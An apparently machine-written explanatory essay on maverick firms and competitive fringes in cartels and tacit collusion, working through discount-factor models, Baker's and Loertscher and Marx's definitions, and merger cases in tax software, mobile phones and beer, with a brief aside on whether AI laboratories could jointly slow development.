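# Maverick firms and competitive fringes: how outsiders unsettle coordination, from cartels to AI laboratories

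## Why is it hard for rival firms to keep to a shared restraint?

In economics, rival firms coordinate when each holds back on price, output or something else they compete over because it expects the others to do the same. Firms that coordinate by explicit agreement form a cartel. When mutual expectation alone keeps them in line, economists call it tacit collusion, though the firms may never have communicated. Such restraint tends to be fragile, in large part because of two kinds of producer. A maverick is the firm that limits how far its industry can coordinate, because its incentives differ from those of its rivals. A competitive fringe is a set of producers outside a cartel who take its price as given and sell as much as is profitable at that price.

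Competition law usually bans cartels, which collude explicitly, but tacit collusion poses much the same economic problem. *Recent Advances in Economic Methodology for Coordinated Effects* (Daubenspeck, Maxwell Koegel and colleagues, 2023) treats the distinction as purely legal. Tacit collusion occurs in familiar industries. The United States Department of Justice holds that the big American airlines have for decades coordinated to raise fares: where their route networks overlap, they respond to a rival's price change on several routes at once, which discourages the rival from competing (Baker, 2021, *Oligopoly Coordination, Economic Analysis, and the Prophylactic Role of Horizontal Merger Enforcement*).

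### The temptation to break ranks

Two filling stations on opposite sides of a road sell the same petrol at the same cost. If they compete freely, each undercuts the other until the price falls to cost and neither earns more than a normal return. If one owner ran both and charged the most profitable price, they would make, say, 100 a week above that return. If the two stations both charge that price, they split the drivers and make 50 each, which both prefer to competing.

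But either station can cut its price by a cent and serve every driver on the road, which brings in almost 100. A station that suspects its rival of planning this has even more reason to cut first. If the two competed for only one week, the restraint would collapse, even if both owners saw clearly that they were giving up profit.

The prospect of lower profits later can keep firms to a shared restraint. Ordover, in *Coordinated Effects in Merger Analysis*, compares three levels of profit: what a firm makes while everyone holds back, the larger amount it makes while it cheats, and the small amount it makes once the others have found out and competition has returned. Deviation, the breaking of a shared restraint for a short-term gain, pays if the profit from cheating is large enough, or lasts long enough, to make up for the low profits afterwards.

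### What coordination needs

Firms that want to hold back together need a shared understanding of the terms and a mechanism that makes it worthwhile for each firm to keep to them. Harrington (2013), in *Evaluating Mergers for Coordinated Effects and the Role of "Parallel Accommodating Conduct"*, follows the economist George Stigler in dividing that mechanism into detecting deviations and punishing them.

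Talking is the easiest way for firms to reach a shared understanding, but it is also the most likely to lead to prosecution, so some firms have found other ways. The chief executive of U-Haul, an American truck-rental company, said on an earnings call that the company was trying to act as a price leader and that it made no sense for its rival Budget to charge less. Harrington also describes the market for turbine generators, where General Electric stopped negotiating with customers and published a price book instead. This would have been foolish if Westinghouse meant to compete, because Westinghouse could have undercut every price in the book. Harrington interprets the book as a message inviting Westinghouse to coordinate. Westinghouse published its own price book and routinely matched General Electric's prices for the next twelve years.

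Even firms willing to keep to a restraint can be unsure what it covers. They may not know, for example, whether an understanding not to cut prices also rules out a better product at the old price or a Christmas promotion. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) raise both questions in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, and suggest that firms whose products differ a lot might find a restraint easy to enforce but almost impossible to define.

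The filling stations can easily detect cheating because they can read each other's signs, but detection is much harder where sellers negotiate discounts in private. A firm that cannot see its rivals' prices has only its own sales to go by, and a bad month may mean that a rival cheated or merely that customers stayed at home. Ivaldi and colleagues model this with two firms and a demand that sometimes vanishes entirely. If the firms forgave every bad period, each could cheat and blame weak demand. They therefore have to answer every bad period with a price war, even when nobody cheated, and the best they can do is make the wars just long enough to deter cheating. If demand vanishes in more than half of all periods, no price war is long enough, and the restraint fails even though both firms would like to keep it.

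Punishment in a cartel is usually milder than the word suggests. Harrington uses it as shorthand for lower future profit, so a price leader punishes its rivals when it withdraws an increase they did not follow. Many cartels only shift some sales from the offender to the other members. To deter cheating, the loss has to exceed the gain from it, and the firms threatening punishment must have an interest in carrying it out, or nobody will believe them. They also have to respond quickly, because a firm that cheats can tie its new customers into long contracts and then has little left to lose.

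The vitamin cartels of the 1990s, in which the Swiss company Roche colluded with other producers around the world, met all three needs. As Daubenspeck and colleagues describe them, the members set production quotas at quarterly meetings, checked compliance against published trade statistics, and threatened to retaliate when they thought a member had exceeded its quota. Several of these cartels lasted until the Department of Justice prosecuted them in 1999, but others had already collapsed on their own.

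### The basic condition

A short calculation shows how patient firms must be to keep to a shared restraint. Suppose n equal-sized firms sell the same good at the same cost, and let π be the profit that a monopolist would earn in one period. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. For a firm that can borrow and lend at 10% a period, δ is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Every firm expects that if any firm undercuts the others once, the restraint will end for good and the price will fall to cost.

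A firm that holds back earns its share in every period:

π/n + δπ/n + δ²π/n + … = π / (n(1 − δ))

A firm that undercuts by a hair takes the whole market once and earns nothing afterwards, so it gets π. Holding back is at least as good if

π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ π, which rearranges to **δ ≥ 1 − 1/n**

Ivaldi and colleagues restate the condition as a ceiling on the interest rate per period, 1/(n − 1), which is perhaps easier to picture.

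| Equal firms | Each firm's share | Lowest discount factor that sustains restraint | Highest interest rate per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.5 | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 0.75 | 33% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.9 | 11% |

The monopoly profit π cancels out, so in this simple setting the restraint is no easier or harder to keep in a rich market than in a poor one. More firms do make it harder. With ten firms, each has only a tenth of the profit to lose if the restraint breaks, and could capture the other nine tenths by breaking it.

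Taken literally, the condition is far too easy to meet. Firms that can change their prices every month face interest rates well below 11% a month. Ordover points out that under the standard model more than a hundred identical firms could sustain the monopoly price if they were reasonably patient, which he calls plainly unreasonable. The result arises partly because the calculation assumes a shared understanding, which a hundred firms would struggle to reach. The condition also establishes only that restraint is possible. The theory equally allows firms to compete as hard as they can in every period, each expecting the others to do the same, and it doesn't determine which outcome will occur. The formula is therefore more useful for showing what makes restraint harder than for predicting where it will occur.

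A shared restraint is harder to keep when firms are slow to respond to cheating. If two firms set their prices for four periods at a time, a cheat has the whole market for four periods before its rival can respond, and the discount factor needed to sustain the restraint rises from 0.5 to 0.84. In general, for two firms and T periods, the required discount factor is the T-th root of one half.

The prospect of new entrants also makes restraint harder to sustain. Ivaldi and colleagues suppose that in each future period an outsider enters with probability μ, for that period only, and sells at cost. Two firms can then sustain collusion only if their discount factor, the weight they put on next period's profit relative to this period's, is at least 1/(2 − μ). An even chance of entry raises that threshold from 0.5 to 0.67. The gain from cheating today is unchanged, but the firms have less future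 profit to lose, because an entrant wipes out the period's profit whether or not they have kept to the restraint.

### Mavericks and fringes

The calculation assumes that all the firms are alike and that all of them take part, which is true of few industries. A maverick can appear when the firms differ, and a fringe can appear when some of them don't take part.

Every participant has to find the restraint worth keeping, so the group can go only as far as its least willing member. If the firms are unequal, one of them may well balk long before the rest. It may have much lower costs than its rivals, and so less to fear from a price war, or it may care more about this year's profit. Such a firm might join only on terms that the others could not accept. Ordover notes that economists often call the most impatient firm a maverick. *Mavericks, Mergers, and Exclusion* (Baker 2002) makes the maverick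 central to its account of coordination, as the firm that constrains the price where an industry coordinates incompletely.

From the 1980s, Southwest Airlines charged much less than the traditional airlines on the same routes, and this kept their fares down too. It happened so regularly that it became known as the "Southwest effect" (Kwoka, Batkeyev and Hummel, 2020, *Endogenous Maverick Behavior*). Southwest's costs were unusually low, but it also seems to have followed a different strategy from its rivals, expanding steadily at their expense.

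A small oil company in Texas is an example of a fringe firm. When the members of OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, agree to limit their output, the world price rises. OPEC doesn't need the Texan company's consent to do this, and the company has no quota or other commitment to break. It doesn't need to undercut anyone. It sells at the higher price and pumps every barrel worth pumping at that price, which leaves less of the market for OPEC.

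Mavericks and fringe firms are easy to confuse because both keep the price lower than the coordinating firms would like, and both are often smaller producers with low costs. Daubenspeck and colleagues describe two ways in which a firm can cap a collusive price. It can take part but be ready to drop out if the price goes any higher, or it can undercut the scheme and so limit how high the others can profitably go. An observer who sees only the price may not be able to tell which is happening. The terms also overlap in the literature. In the model of Kwoka and colleagues, the maverick is a small, low-cost producer that sells its entire capacity at whatever price its large rival sets, as a fringe producer does. The same firm finds it profitable to cooperate once it has grown large enough, so it may not remain a maverick.

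The difficulty depends partly on whether the other firms can maintain the restraint without the maverick. OPEC can restrain its output while Texan producers keep drilling, but it loses sales and may not tolerate the loss. A group that needs the maverick's cooperation must settle for a restraint the maverick will accept, or have no restraint at all.

### Restraint on things other than price

Ivaldi and colleagues extend this reasoning from price to output and, with more caveats, to building new capacity. It may also apply to the pace of AI development. In 2026, some heads of the leading AI laboratories (the developers of the most capable models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) proposed slowing down together so that safety work could keep up. If they tried, the laboratories would face a version of the filling stations' problem. Each might prefer that everyone slowed, but each could gain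 by carrying on while the others did. Ivaldi and colleagues thought collusion on research and development "very unlikely", because rivals cannot easily monitor it and its results are uncertain and take a long time to arrive. They had in mind firms that restrain research for profit, but research would be no easier to monitor if the motive were safety.

Some AI developers also publish their models' parameters, or weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. Anyone with the hardware can run or modify these open-weight models. A closed model stays on machines that its developer controls, and customers pay for access. A developer that has released a model's weights cannot recall the copies, even if it later decides to join a restraint, whereas a filling station can reverse a price cut the next morning.

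## How can one firm with different incentives hold down everyone's price?

Firms that coordinate seldom reach the price a monopolist would charge. They tend to settle between that price and the competitive one. Baker built his theory of the maverick on this observation. He argued that the firm most ready to break away keeps the price from rising further.

### Where the price stops

The higher the shared price, the more a firm earns on each customer it takes from its rivals by undercutting them. In many markets this gain grows faster than the firm's interest in preserving the restraint, so each firm has a ceiling above which it will undercut. If three firms have ceilings of 62, 68 and 75, the shared price can rise only to 62. The second and third firms would both like to charge 68, but at 63 the first firm would undercut them, they would have to respond, and the restraint would collapse. The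 first firm is the maverick, although it may not look like one, since it charges 62 like everyone else.

If the third firm becomes more patient and its ceiling rises from 75 to 85, the price doesn't change. If the first firm's ceiling rises from 62 to 66, all three can charge 66. If it rises to 80, the price stops at 68, because the second firm is now the maverick. Baker concludes that a change in the maverick's incentives moves the price, while a change in another firm's may not. The other firms still matter a little. If the third firm's ceiling fell to 60, it would become the maverick. If it became better at retaliating, the first firm would have more to fear from cheating and might accept a higher price.

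American airlines used to announce planned fare increases in computer reservation systems and wait to see whether all their competitors followed. Course material from McGraw Hill, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, describes how one airline could block an increase by not matching it, because the others would not risk losing customers to it. After the Justice Department barred this signalling, many airlines raised fares at weekends, when they sell few tickets, and withdrew the increase on Monday if competitors had not matched it. The airline that wanted the smallest increase could therefore limit how much the others raised their fares.

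Price leaders have the same difficulty. Miller, in *Oligopolistic Price Leadership and Mergers*, models a leader that announces a nonbinding markup above the competitive price and a coalition of firms that then adopts it. To keep the whole coalition together, the leader has to propose a markup that the most reluctant follower will accept.

The basic model of tacit collusion has no such ceilings, because a firm patient enough to resist cheating at a price of 62 would also resist at the monopoly price. The gain from cheating and the loss from being caught grow in proportion as the price rises. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that this all-or-nothing result is peculiar to the simple case. More generally, firms within a certain range of patience can keep the price above the competitive level but below the monopoly price, and more patient firms can keep it higher. Baker's argument applies in this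 range.

### One impatient firm among patient ones

Even the all-or-nothing model can show how one firm prevents coordination. The earlier assumptions still hold, including that a single act of undercutting ends the restraint for good, but now the firms may differ in size and patience. Firm i gets a share sᵢ of the monopoly profit π, and its discount factor, the weight it gives to next period's profit, is δᵢ. It holds back if

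sᵢπ / (1 − δᵢ) ≥ π, which rearranges to **sᵢ ≥ 1 − δᵢ**

A firm with a discount factor of 0.8 needs at least a fifth of the market, and a firm at 0.5 needs at least half. A division of the market can satisfy every firm only if these minimum shares add up to 1 or less.

Four firms at 0.8 need at least 0.2 of the market each, or 0.8 in all, so they can agree with a fifth of the market to spare. If a firm at 0.5 replaces one of them, the minimum shares add up to 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.1, which is more than the whole market, so no division works. If the three patient firms gave the impatient one its half, they would have 0.5 left to share but need 0.6, and one of them would cheat instead.

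Suppose that a patient firm buys the impatient one and runs it with its own long view. Three firms remain, they need only 0.6 in all, and they can hold the monopoly price. With these numbers, however, any merger among the four would do. If two of the patient firms merged and left the impatient one alone, the total would fall to 0.9, which is also low enough. The impatient firm has to be more extreme before its removal becomes decisive, as the sums of the minimum shares show:

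| | Fourth firm at 0.5 | Fourth firm at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No merger | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| A patient firm buys the impatient one | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Two patient firms merge | 0.9 | 1.1 |

When the fourth firm has a discount factor of 0.3, coordination becomes possible only if a patient firm buys it. Ivaldi and colleagues work through a market of three firms. By their formula, two firms with discount factors of 0.8 can leave the third up to 0.6 of the market, which is enough to make it coordinate only if its own discount factor is at least 0.4.

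The example also qualifies the claim that the other firms' incentives may not matter. If the three patient firms moved from 0.8 to 0.85, they would need only 0.45 of the market between them and could give the firm at 0.5 its half. If shares were fixed at a quarter each, this extra patience would not help, and the firms could not coordinate until the impatient one reached 0.75. Firms that coordinate tacitly will often find it hard to shift shares, because they would have to work out who should give up what without talking to each other. Baker's argument probably fits them better than it fits a cartel that can negotiate.

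A discount factor of 0.5, equivalent to an interest rate of 100% per period, is plausible for a firm in financial trouble, because it may not survive to collect next period's profit. If a firm with a discount factor of 0.8 has a three-in-eight chance of going bankrupt first, it weighs that profit at 0.8 × 5/8 = 0.5. Ivaldi and colleagues use the same arithmetic for firms that an outside innovator might wipe out. They also warn that what makes a firm a maverick matters, because it may be temporary. A distressed firm that finds new money could become as patient as its rivals within weeks.

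The length of a period also matters. If rivals could respond to cheating twice as fast, each period would be half as long, and the discount factors of 0.8 and 0.5 would rise to about 0.89 and 0.71. The four firms would then need 0.61 of the market instead of 1.1, and the impatient firm would no longer prevent coordination. A firm can therefore stop being a maverick because its rivals notice and respond to its cheating sooner.

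### A firm with lower costs

A firm with unusually low costs wants a lower price than its rivals do and has less to fear from a price war. A small example can separate the two effects.

Suppose customers buy 100 − p units at price p. A monopolist with unit cost c would earn (p − c)(100 − p), which is highest at p = (100 + c)/2. A firm with a unit cost of 40 therefore wants a price of 70, and one with a unit cost of 20 wants 60. The low-cost firm makes more on each unit, so it loses more from each sale that a higher price drives away.

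| Price | Profit from the whole market at unit cost 20 | Profit from the whole market at unit cost 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 65 | 1,575 | 875 |
| 70 | 1,500 | 900 |

The firms disagree only mildly about the target price. If they compromised on 65, each would give up less than 3% of what it would earn with the same market share at its preferred price. They might still struggle to reach that compromise without talking to each other.

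The low-cost firm's profit in a price war matters more. If the restraint broke down, the firm could charge just under 40, which its rival could not match without making a loss. It would sell about 60 units at a profit of 20 each, or 1,200 a period. Half the market at its preferred price would bring it only 800, so it would refuse an equal split however patient it was.

Suppose both firms have a discount factor of 0.8. By cheating, the low-cost firm could make 1,600 once and 1,200 in every later period, worth the same as a steady 1,280. At a shared price of 60, it makes 1,280 if it has 80% of the market. The high-cost firm needs the other 20%, so an agreement is barely possible. At 70, the low-cost firm would need 85%, leaving too little for the high-cost firm. The shared price therefore cannot go above 60. The high-cost firm would prefer 70 and is patient enough to keep to it, but it has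 to accept 60, the price that suits its rival.

Ivaldi and colleagues show, in a simpler market, that giving the low-cost firm a larger share helps but never fully makes up for the difference in costs. They also cite laboratory experiments by Mason, Phillips and Nowell (1992), in which pairs of players cooperated more often when their costs were equal. A better product has much the same effect as a lower cost. If customers will pay 10 more for one firm's version, that firm is in the same position as one that makes the ordinary version for 10 less.

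A maverick can also lose its cost advantage. Southwest Airlines, whose low fares used to bring down its rivals' fares, spent 7.4 cents to fly one seat one mile in 2002, against an average of 10.3 cents at the older airlines. By 2012, according to Kwoka and colleagues, Southwest spent 14.8 cents and the older airlines 14.2. Between 2007 and 2012 Southwest cut nearly 10% of its domestic departures, a form of restraint the older airlines already practised. One would expect such cuts from a maverick whose incentives had moved closer to its rivals'. But they are weak evidence of that change, because the recession of 2008 and 2009 gave every airline a reason to cut flights, and Southwest later regained some of its cost advantage.

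Unequal firms do sometimes collude. In one sample of prosecuted cartels, the economists Davies and Olczak report, there were six members on average, and often more, and the members frequently differed considerably in size. They contrast this with the evidence on tacit collusion, though they caution that this evidence is too indirect to settle the matter. The difference is probably that cartel members can talk. They can compensate a reluctant firm with money or with concessions in another market, and they can check on each other more often. If so, a firm with unusual costs may be enough to prevent tacit collusion but only a nuisance to a cartel.

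### Capacity, size and strategy

A firm with spare capacity can serve the customers it takes from its rivals. Ivaldi and colleagues find that the firm with the most capacity is the hardest to keep in a collusive agreement, since it gains the most by undercutting and its smaller rivals can do less to punish it. If customers want 100 units and two firms can make 60 each, collusion requires a discount factor of at least 0.5, as in the basic case. If one can make 90 and the other 30, it requires at least 0.75, even when they divide sales in proportion to capacity. The larger firm is therefore more likely to be the maverick, which doesn't fit well with the usual picture of a small challenger.

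A small market share seems to make a firm more likely to undercut a coordinated price. By the condition for unequal firms, a firm with a tenth of the market needs a discount factor of at least 0.9 to keep to that price. *There's always a reason to block a merger* (2019), a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, describes a model by Louis Kaplow and Carl Shapiro in which the firm with the smallest share may be the maverick. Kaplow and Shapiro note that if every firm has the same costs and faces the same demand, it is unclear why their shares should differ. The common solution is to assume that costs differ, and the post infers that being a maverick is then merely a matter of cost.

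But the two arguments may point to different firms. A high-cost firm tends to have a small share, whereas a low-cost firm has the least to fear from a price war. In the market with unit costs of 20 and 40, the low-cost firm demanded 80% and left exactly the 20% that its rival needed. If the low-cost firm had taken any more, the high-cost firm would have been the one to cheat. So which firm is closer to breaking away depends on how they have divided the market as well as on their costs.

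Some mavericks appear to differ mainly in strategy. In John Kwoka's 1989 model, the maverick has different beliefs about how its rivals would respond if it changed its price or output. Kwoka and colleagues concede that this doesn't explain why one firm would adopt a more aggressive strategy. A different technology could be part of the reason. A firm that uses different inputs from its rivals may see its costs fall when theirs rise, and so want to cut its price when they want to raise theirs.

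Kwoka and colleagues also object that lists of such traits do not define a maverick. Every industry has a firm with the lowest costs, and many sometimes have idle capacity, yet not every industry has a disruptive firm. Baker's theory can accommodate this objection, because in it a trait matters only if it gives a firm the lowest ceiling, and how much that firm matters depends on how much higher the next ceiling is. If three firms have ceilings of 62, 63 and 75, the first is the maverick, but its disappearance would raise the price by only 1.

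### An exact definition

In *Coordinated Effects in Merger Review*, Loertscher and Marx (2021) try to define precisely a notion they call widely used but rarely rigorously defined. They consider whether every firm in a given group would willingly join a scheme to divide the market. In an earlier version of the work, as Kwoka and colleagues describe it, the firms are suppliers bidding for contracts. The group selects one member to bid, each with some probability, and the others stand aside. Each member therefore bids less often than it would under competition, but faces less competition when it does.

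Suppose a supplier makes an average of 3 per contract when everyone bids and 10 when it bids alone for the group. It will join if the group selects it at least 30% of the time. Three such suppliers need a total of 90%, so they can take turns. Now suppose one of them is stronger and makes 5 when everyone bids, perhaps because it often has the lowest cost. It needs to be selected half the time, which raises the total to 110%, so the scheme fails. If the strong supplier left the market, the other two would compete less fiercely and also earn more from taking turns. If each then needed 40%, the total would be 80% and they could coordinate.

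The strong supplier is a maverick in Loertscher and Marx's sense because its presence makes otherwise profitable coordination unprofitable for the group.

Baker's maverick limits how high the price goes in an industry that already coordinates to some extent, and if that firm disappears, the price rises to the next firm's ceiling. A maverick as Loertscher and Marx define it keeps a group from coordinating at all. The reasons for a maverick's reluctance also differ. Baker's is on the verge of cheating, so its patience and the speed of its rivals' punishment matter. Loertscher and Marx ask whether a firm would rather take part than compete, and a firm may refuse even if nobody could ever cheat. The low-cost firm that earned 1,200 in a price war, for example, would refuse an equal split that gave it 800.

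Their definition is also relative to a group. A firm might prevent one set of rivals from dividing the market but make no difference to another set, and competition from outside the group affects whether its members are willing to take part. This is useful for judging mergers, because Loertscher and Marx can test whether a merger would make an unwilling group willing. It also ties the definition closely to its setting. Kwoka and colleagues think the relevant probabilities would be hard to establish in practice, and the framework is hard to apply to ordinary markets in which firms choose prices or quantities.

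### Aggressive firms that do not affect the price

A firm might sell 3% of an industry's output, charge a fifth less than its rivals and advertise its low price heavily. If it takes so few customers that its rivals leave their price unchanged, it isn't a maverick in Baker's sense, because their price would be the same without it. It isn't one in Loertscher and Marx's sense either, unless its presence determines whether the other firms can coordinate.

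Rivals may well find it cheaper to tolerate such a firm than to discipline it. In the example with four firms, the impatient one caused so much trouble because it could serve the whole market. If it could serve only a tenth, cheating would bring it at most a tenth of the monopoly profit, and even at a discount factor of 0.5 it would accept 5% of the market. The others could leave it in the competitive fringe, selling everything it can make, and still have 90% of the market.

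Kwoka and colleagues use the word more broadly, since the small firm in their model counts as a maverick however little it affects the price. With demand of 1 − p and a unit cost of 0.2 for its large rival, the two would charge 0.60 if they cooperated. A small firm with a capacity of 0.02 brings the price down to 0.59 by acting independently, and one with a capacity of 0.20 brings it down to 0.50. Both behave in the same way, but customers would hardly notice the first firm's effect on the price. Beyond a capacity of 0.20 the small firm prefers to cooperate, so a maverick has its greatest effect on the price at about that capacity.

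Current sales can also understate a firm's influence. A firm with 3% of sales and enough idle capacity to supply 30% could take a large part of its rivals' business within weeks. Its rivals may keep their prices low enough to prevent this, which makes the firm a maverick even though it stays small and seems to do nothing unusual.

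## How do authorities recognise a maverick, and what happens when one is bought?

A competition authority usually reviews a merger before it takes place, so it has to predict whether the buyer would only gain customers or would also remove the firm that holds down everyone's price. In the United States, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) publish guidelines on how they make such predictions. The agencies have warned against the loss of mavericks since 1992, but what they mean by the word has changed.

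### What the guidelines look for

In 1992 the agencies defined a maverick by its incentives, as a firm that stands to gain more than most of its rivals by departing from the terms of coordination. Their example was firms that are "unusually disruptive and competitive influences in the market". The German economists Engel and Ockenfels quote this description in *Maverick*.

By 2010 the agencies defined a maverick primarily as a firm that "plays a disruptive role in the market to the benefit of ...". The economist Eric Fruits, who criticised the idea on Truth on the Market, lists the agencies' four examples. A firm might threaten to disrupt the market with a new technology or business model, have an incentive to lead price cuts and resist increases, refuse to follow the industry's norms of cooperation, or be able and willing to expand quickly using idle capacity. The list mixes things a firm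 has done with reasons it might do them.

In 2010 the agencies also made it easier to argue that firms would coordinate. Under the 1992 guidelines, they had to show that firms could agree on terms and could detect and punish deviations. Collins (2014), in *Horizontal Mergers*, a set of lecture slides for Yale Law School, calls punishment especially hard to prove. In 2010 the agencies looked instead at general features of the market, such as how easily rivals can see each other's prices. They added that retaliation is unlikely to deter a firm with a small share that can expand quickly, because it has little to lose.

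Under the 2023 guidelines, a maverick is a firm with a disruptive presence, and it reduces the risk of coordination only while it keeps the incentives that make it disruptive. A merger can therefore do harm by changing a maverick's incentives, even if the firm and its brand survive. This is close to Baker's theory, in which the price depends on what the maverick would gain by undercutting it.

The European Commission added mavericks to its guidelines in 2004. As Kwoka and colleagues summarise the definition, a maverick has a history of disruptive behaviour, fails to follow price increases, or otherwise has an incentive to pursue a different strategy. The Commission also uses a broader idea, the "important competitive force", which does not depend on coordination. If such a firm merges with a rival, the merged company may raise its prices because some customers who leave one of its brands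 will move to the other. Economists call this a unilateral effect, as distinct from the coordinated effect of removing a maverick.

In 2016 the Commission relied partly on this broader idea when it stopped the mobile operator Three from buying O2, which would have reduced the number of British mobile networks from four to three. Three's parent, CK Telecoms, appealed, and the General Court of the European Union annulled the decision in 2020, partly because it held that an important competitive force must stand out from its rivals in its effect on competition. In 2023 the Court of Justice rejected that test as too strict and sent the case back. A firm counts as an important competitive force if it influences competition more than its market share would suggest, even if it is not unusually aggressive on price. The Commission can therefore object to a merger involving a firm like Three without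 showing that the firm is a maverick in Baker's sense.

Authorities mention mavericks fairly often but seldom build a case on them. Coate (2006), cited by Kwoka and colleagues, found that nearly 20% of the mergers the FTC challenged over coordination between 1993 and 2003 involved an alleged maverick. The allegation usually supported some other argument. In Europe, a review of 274 merger investigations since 2000 found references to mavericks in 22, and the Commission pursued the argument successfully in only five.

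### Three ways to find one

Baker proposed looking at a firm's past conduct, how the market responds to shocks, and features that tend to make a firm a maverick.

An investigator can most easily start with conduct, noting which firm cuts its price first or refuses to follow an increase. This would identify the airline that blocked its competitors' fare increases by not matching them. But the method can miss a maverick that charges the same as everyone else, and evidence of past conduct can go out of date. On a call with investors in 2011, Delta said it would extend its planned capacity cuts of 2–3%, and American said it would cut a further 0.5%. Southwest, whose low fares had made it the best-known maverick in the industry, told the same investors that its capacity would stay flat "or slightly down". An investigator who relied on Southwest's conduct in the 1990s would not have expected this.

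Baker's second method, which can be more revealing, is to look for a firm whose circumstances move the whole market when a shock hits only that firm. The shared price depends more on the maverick's incentives than on any other firm's.

Comparisons between places can also help identify a maverick. Eckert and West, whose work Engel and Ockenfels describe, compared petrol prices in Ottawa and Vancouver, where tacit collusion seemed equally feasible. Prices were much more varied and volatile in Ottawa, which they traced to a maverick. For airlines, Kwoka and colleagues report that Southwest's presence on a route in 2009 and 2010 lowered the older airlines' fares by about 27% on average. The effect was 21% where Southwest had less than a quarter of the route. Fares were a further 8.9% lower where it had between a quarter and a half, and a further 7.4% lower where it had between a half and three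 quarters. Above that, a larger share brought no further reduction. Southwest chose which routes to fly, so some of the difference may come from the routes themselves, but the pattern suggests that it competed less aggressively where it dominated.

Baker's third method relies on a firm's characteristics and needs no history of its behaviour. An investigator looks for unusually low costs, idle capacity, an ability to expand without rivals noticing, or a tendency to discount future profits heavily. Breunig and Menezes used characteristics chosen in advance to search for mavericks among Australian mortgage lenders. The New Zealand guidelines also list such features, including a different business model. The method's weakness is that many firms with these features are not mavericks. The features are perhaps most useful for explaining behaviour that an investigator has already observed, and for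 predicting whether it would survive a merger.

If none of the methods identifies a maverick, or if the merger's effect on the maverick's incentives is unclear, Baker would have courts presume harm from any merger that noticeably reduces the number of firms in a market with few, because such a merger may well involve the maverick. The merging firms could rebut that presumption with evidence.

### Tax software

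The FTC and the Justice Department measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results. A market with a single firm scores 10,000, and one with ten equal firms scores 1,000. Under the 2010 guidelines, the agencies presumed harm if a merger raised the score by more than 200 points to a total above 2,500.

In 2011 H&R Block, which had 15.6% of the American market for do-it-yourself tax software, tried to buy TaxACT, which had 12.8%. Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, had 62.2%. Collins calculates that the merger would have raised the market's concentration score from 4,291 to 4,691. The Justice Department sued, arguing in part that TaxACT was a maverick. Its evidence included a press release in which TaxACT called itself a maverick.

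The judge found the argument over the word unhelpful and described the press release as little more than "a game of semantic gotcha". TaxACT had been aggressive and innovative, she wrote, but so had H&R Block and Intuit. Fruits quotes this passage as a sign that judges are losing patience with the maverick concept. She nevertheless found that TaxACT played a special role in restraining prices, based on the kind of evidence that Baker's first method calls for. TaxACT had broken with the industry's pricing by offering free federal tax returns to everyone, which its rivals later matched, and it still relied on free products more than they did.

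She blocked the merger. The concentration figures had already shifted the burden to the companies, which had to produce evidence that something about this industry would prevent collusion. The maverick finding strengthened a case that the government might have won without it. Collins knew of no merger case that the government had won in court without the presumption created by such figures.

Courts seem reluctant to go much further. According to Cornerstone Research's *Are we there yet* (2025), they have doubted predictions of coordination when there was no evidence that the firms already coordinated, or when the evidence was old or conditions had changed. But a maverick may be the reason an industry has not coordinated, in which case the evidence courts want will appear only after the maverick has been bought.

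### Mobile phones

The Justice Department also sued in 2011 to stop AT&T from buying T-Mobile, which had 11% of American wireless subscribers. The department cited T-Mobile's disruptive pricing plans, its improved high-speed network and its ambition to reach 17% within several years. AT&T abandoned the deal before a court ruled.

T-Mobile's share did reach 17% by the end of 2016, though Fruits attributes about half of the increase to its merger with MetroPCS, a smaller operator. Over the same period Verizon's share rose from 33% to 35% and AT&T's stayed at 32%. Fruits concludes that T-Mobile had mostly taken customers from small competitors, and that it isn't clear whether T-Mobile ever threatened the two leaders.

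But market shares can't settle this. If AT&T and Verizon responded to T-Mobile by offering better terms, they would have kept their customers and their shares would have barely moved. In Baker's theory, a maverick has this effect because the other firms hold their prices down to avoid losing business to it. The relevant evidence is what the two leaders charged and offered. T-Mobile dropped two-year contracts in 2013 and its larger rivals later followed, which suggests they did respond, although it doesn't measure how much customers saved.

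Fruits also quotes Geoffrey Manne, who objected that a firm isn't a maverick merely because it sells a less valuable product at a lower price. Fruits adds that T-Mobile did this in 2011, when it lagged behind its rivals in introducing 4G. Such a firm could still be a maverick, though, because enough customers may regard its cheaper service as a substitute to limit what the better networks can charge.

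When T-Mobile proposed to buy Sprint, Gene Kimmelman of the consumer group Public Knowledge called both firms mavericks. He argued that a combined company about as large as AT&T would no longer need to disrupt the market. Fruits complained that Kimmelman offered no mechanism for this change. Kwoka and colleagues have since modelled one, in which a small firm gains more from cooperating once its capacity is large enough.

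The Justice Department nevertheless approved the merger, on the condition that the companies sell Sprint's prepaid business and other assets to Dish, a satellite television company. Several states sued to block it and lost in February 2020. The judge thought Sprint too weak to remain an important competitor, expected T-Mobile to keep competing hard, and accepted that Dish would become a "disruptive 'maverick'" with low prices. Kwoka and colleagues point out that nobody explained how the maverick role would pass to Dish.

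Baker's structural features gave reasons to doubt that Dish would become the independent fourth competitor the settlement had promised. Dish had no mobile network of its own and was to resell T-Mobile's while it built one, so a rival would supply much of its capacity at first. Dish did build a network, but in 2025 its parent, EchoStar, agreed to sell large amounts of spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX and to serve its mobile customers mainly over AT&T's network, which left Dish hardly independent. Dish's outcome doesn't establish how the merger affected prices, because that also depends on how Sprint would have fared alone.

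### What happened to the price of American beer

The beer industry provides much better evidence on prices. In 2007 SABMiller and Molson Coors, the second- and third-largest brewers in the United States, proposed to combine their American operations as MillerCoors. Their main rival was Anheuser-Busch, the maker of Budweiser, which soon became part of Anheuser-Busch InBev (ABI).

The Justice Department approved the joint venture between Miller and Coors without conditions in June 2008, expecting little harm. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How the MillerCoors joint venture changed competition in U.S. brewing*, the department reasoned that the two brewers competed more with Anheuser-Busch than with each other, and that they could save on shipping by brewing each other's beer closer to where people drank it.

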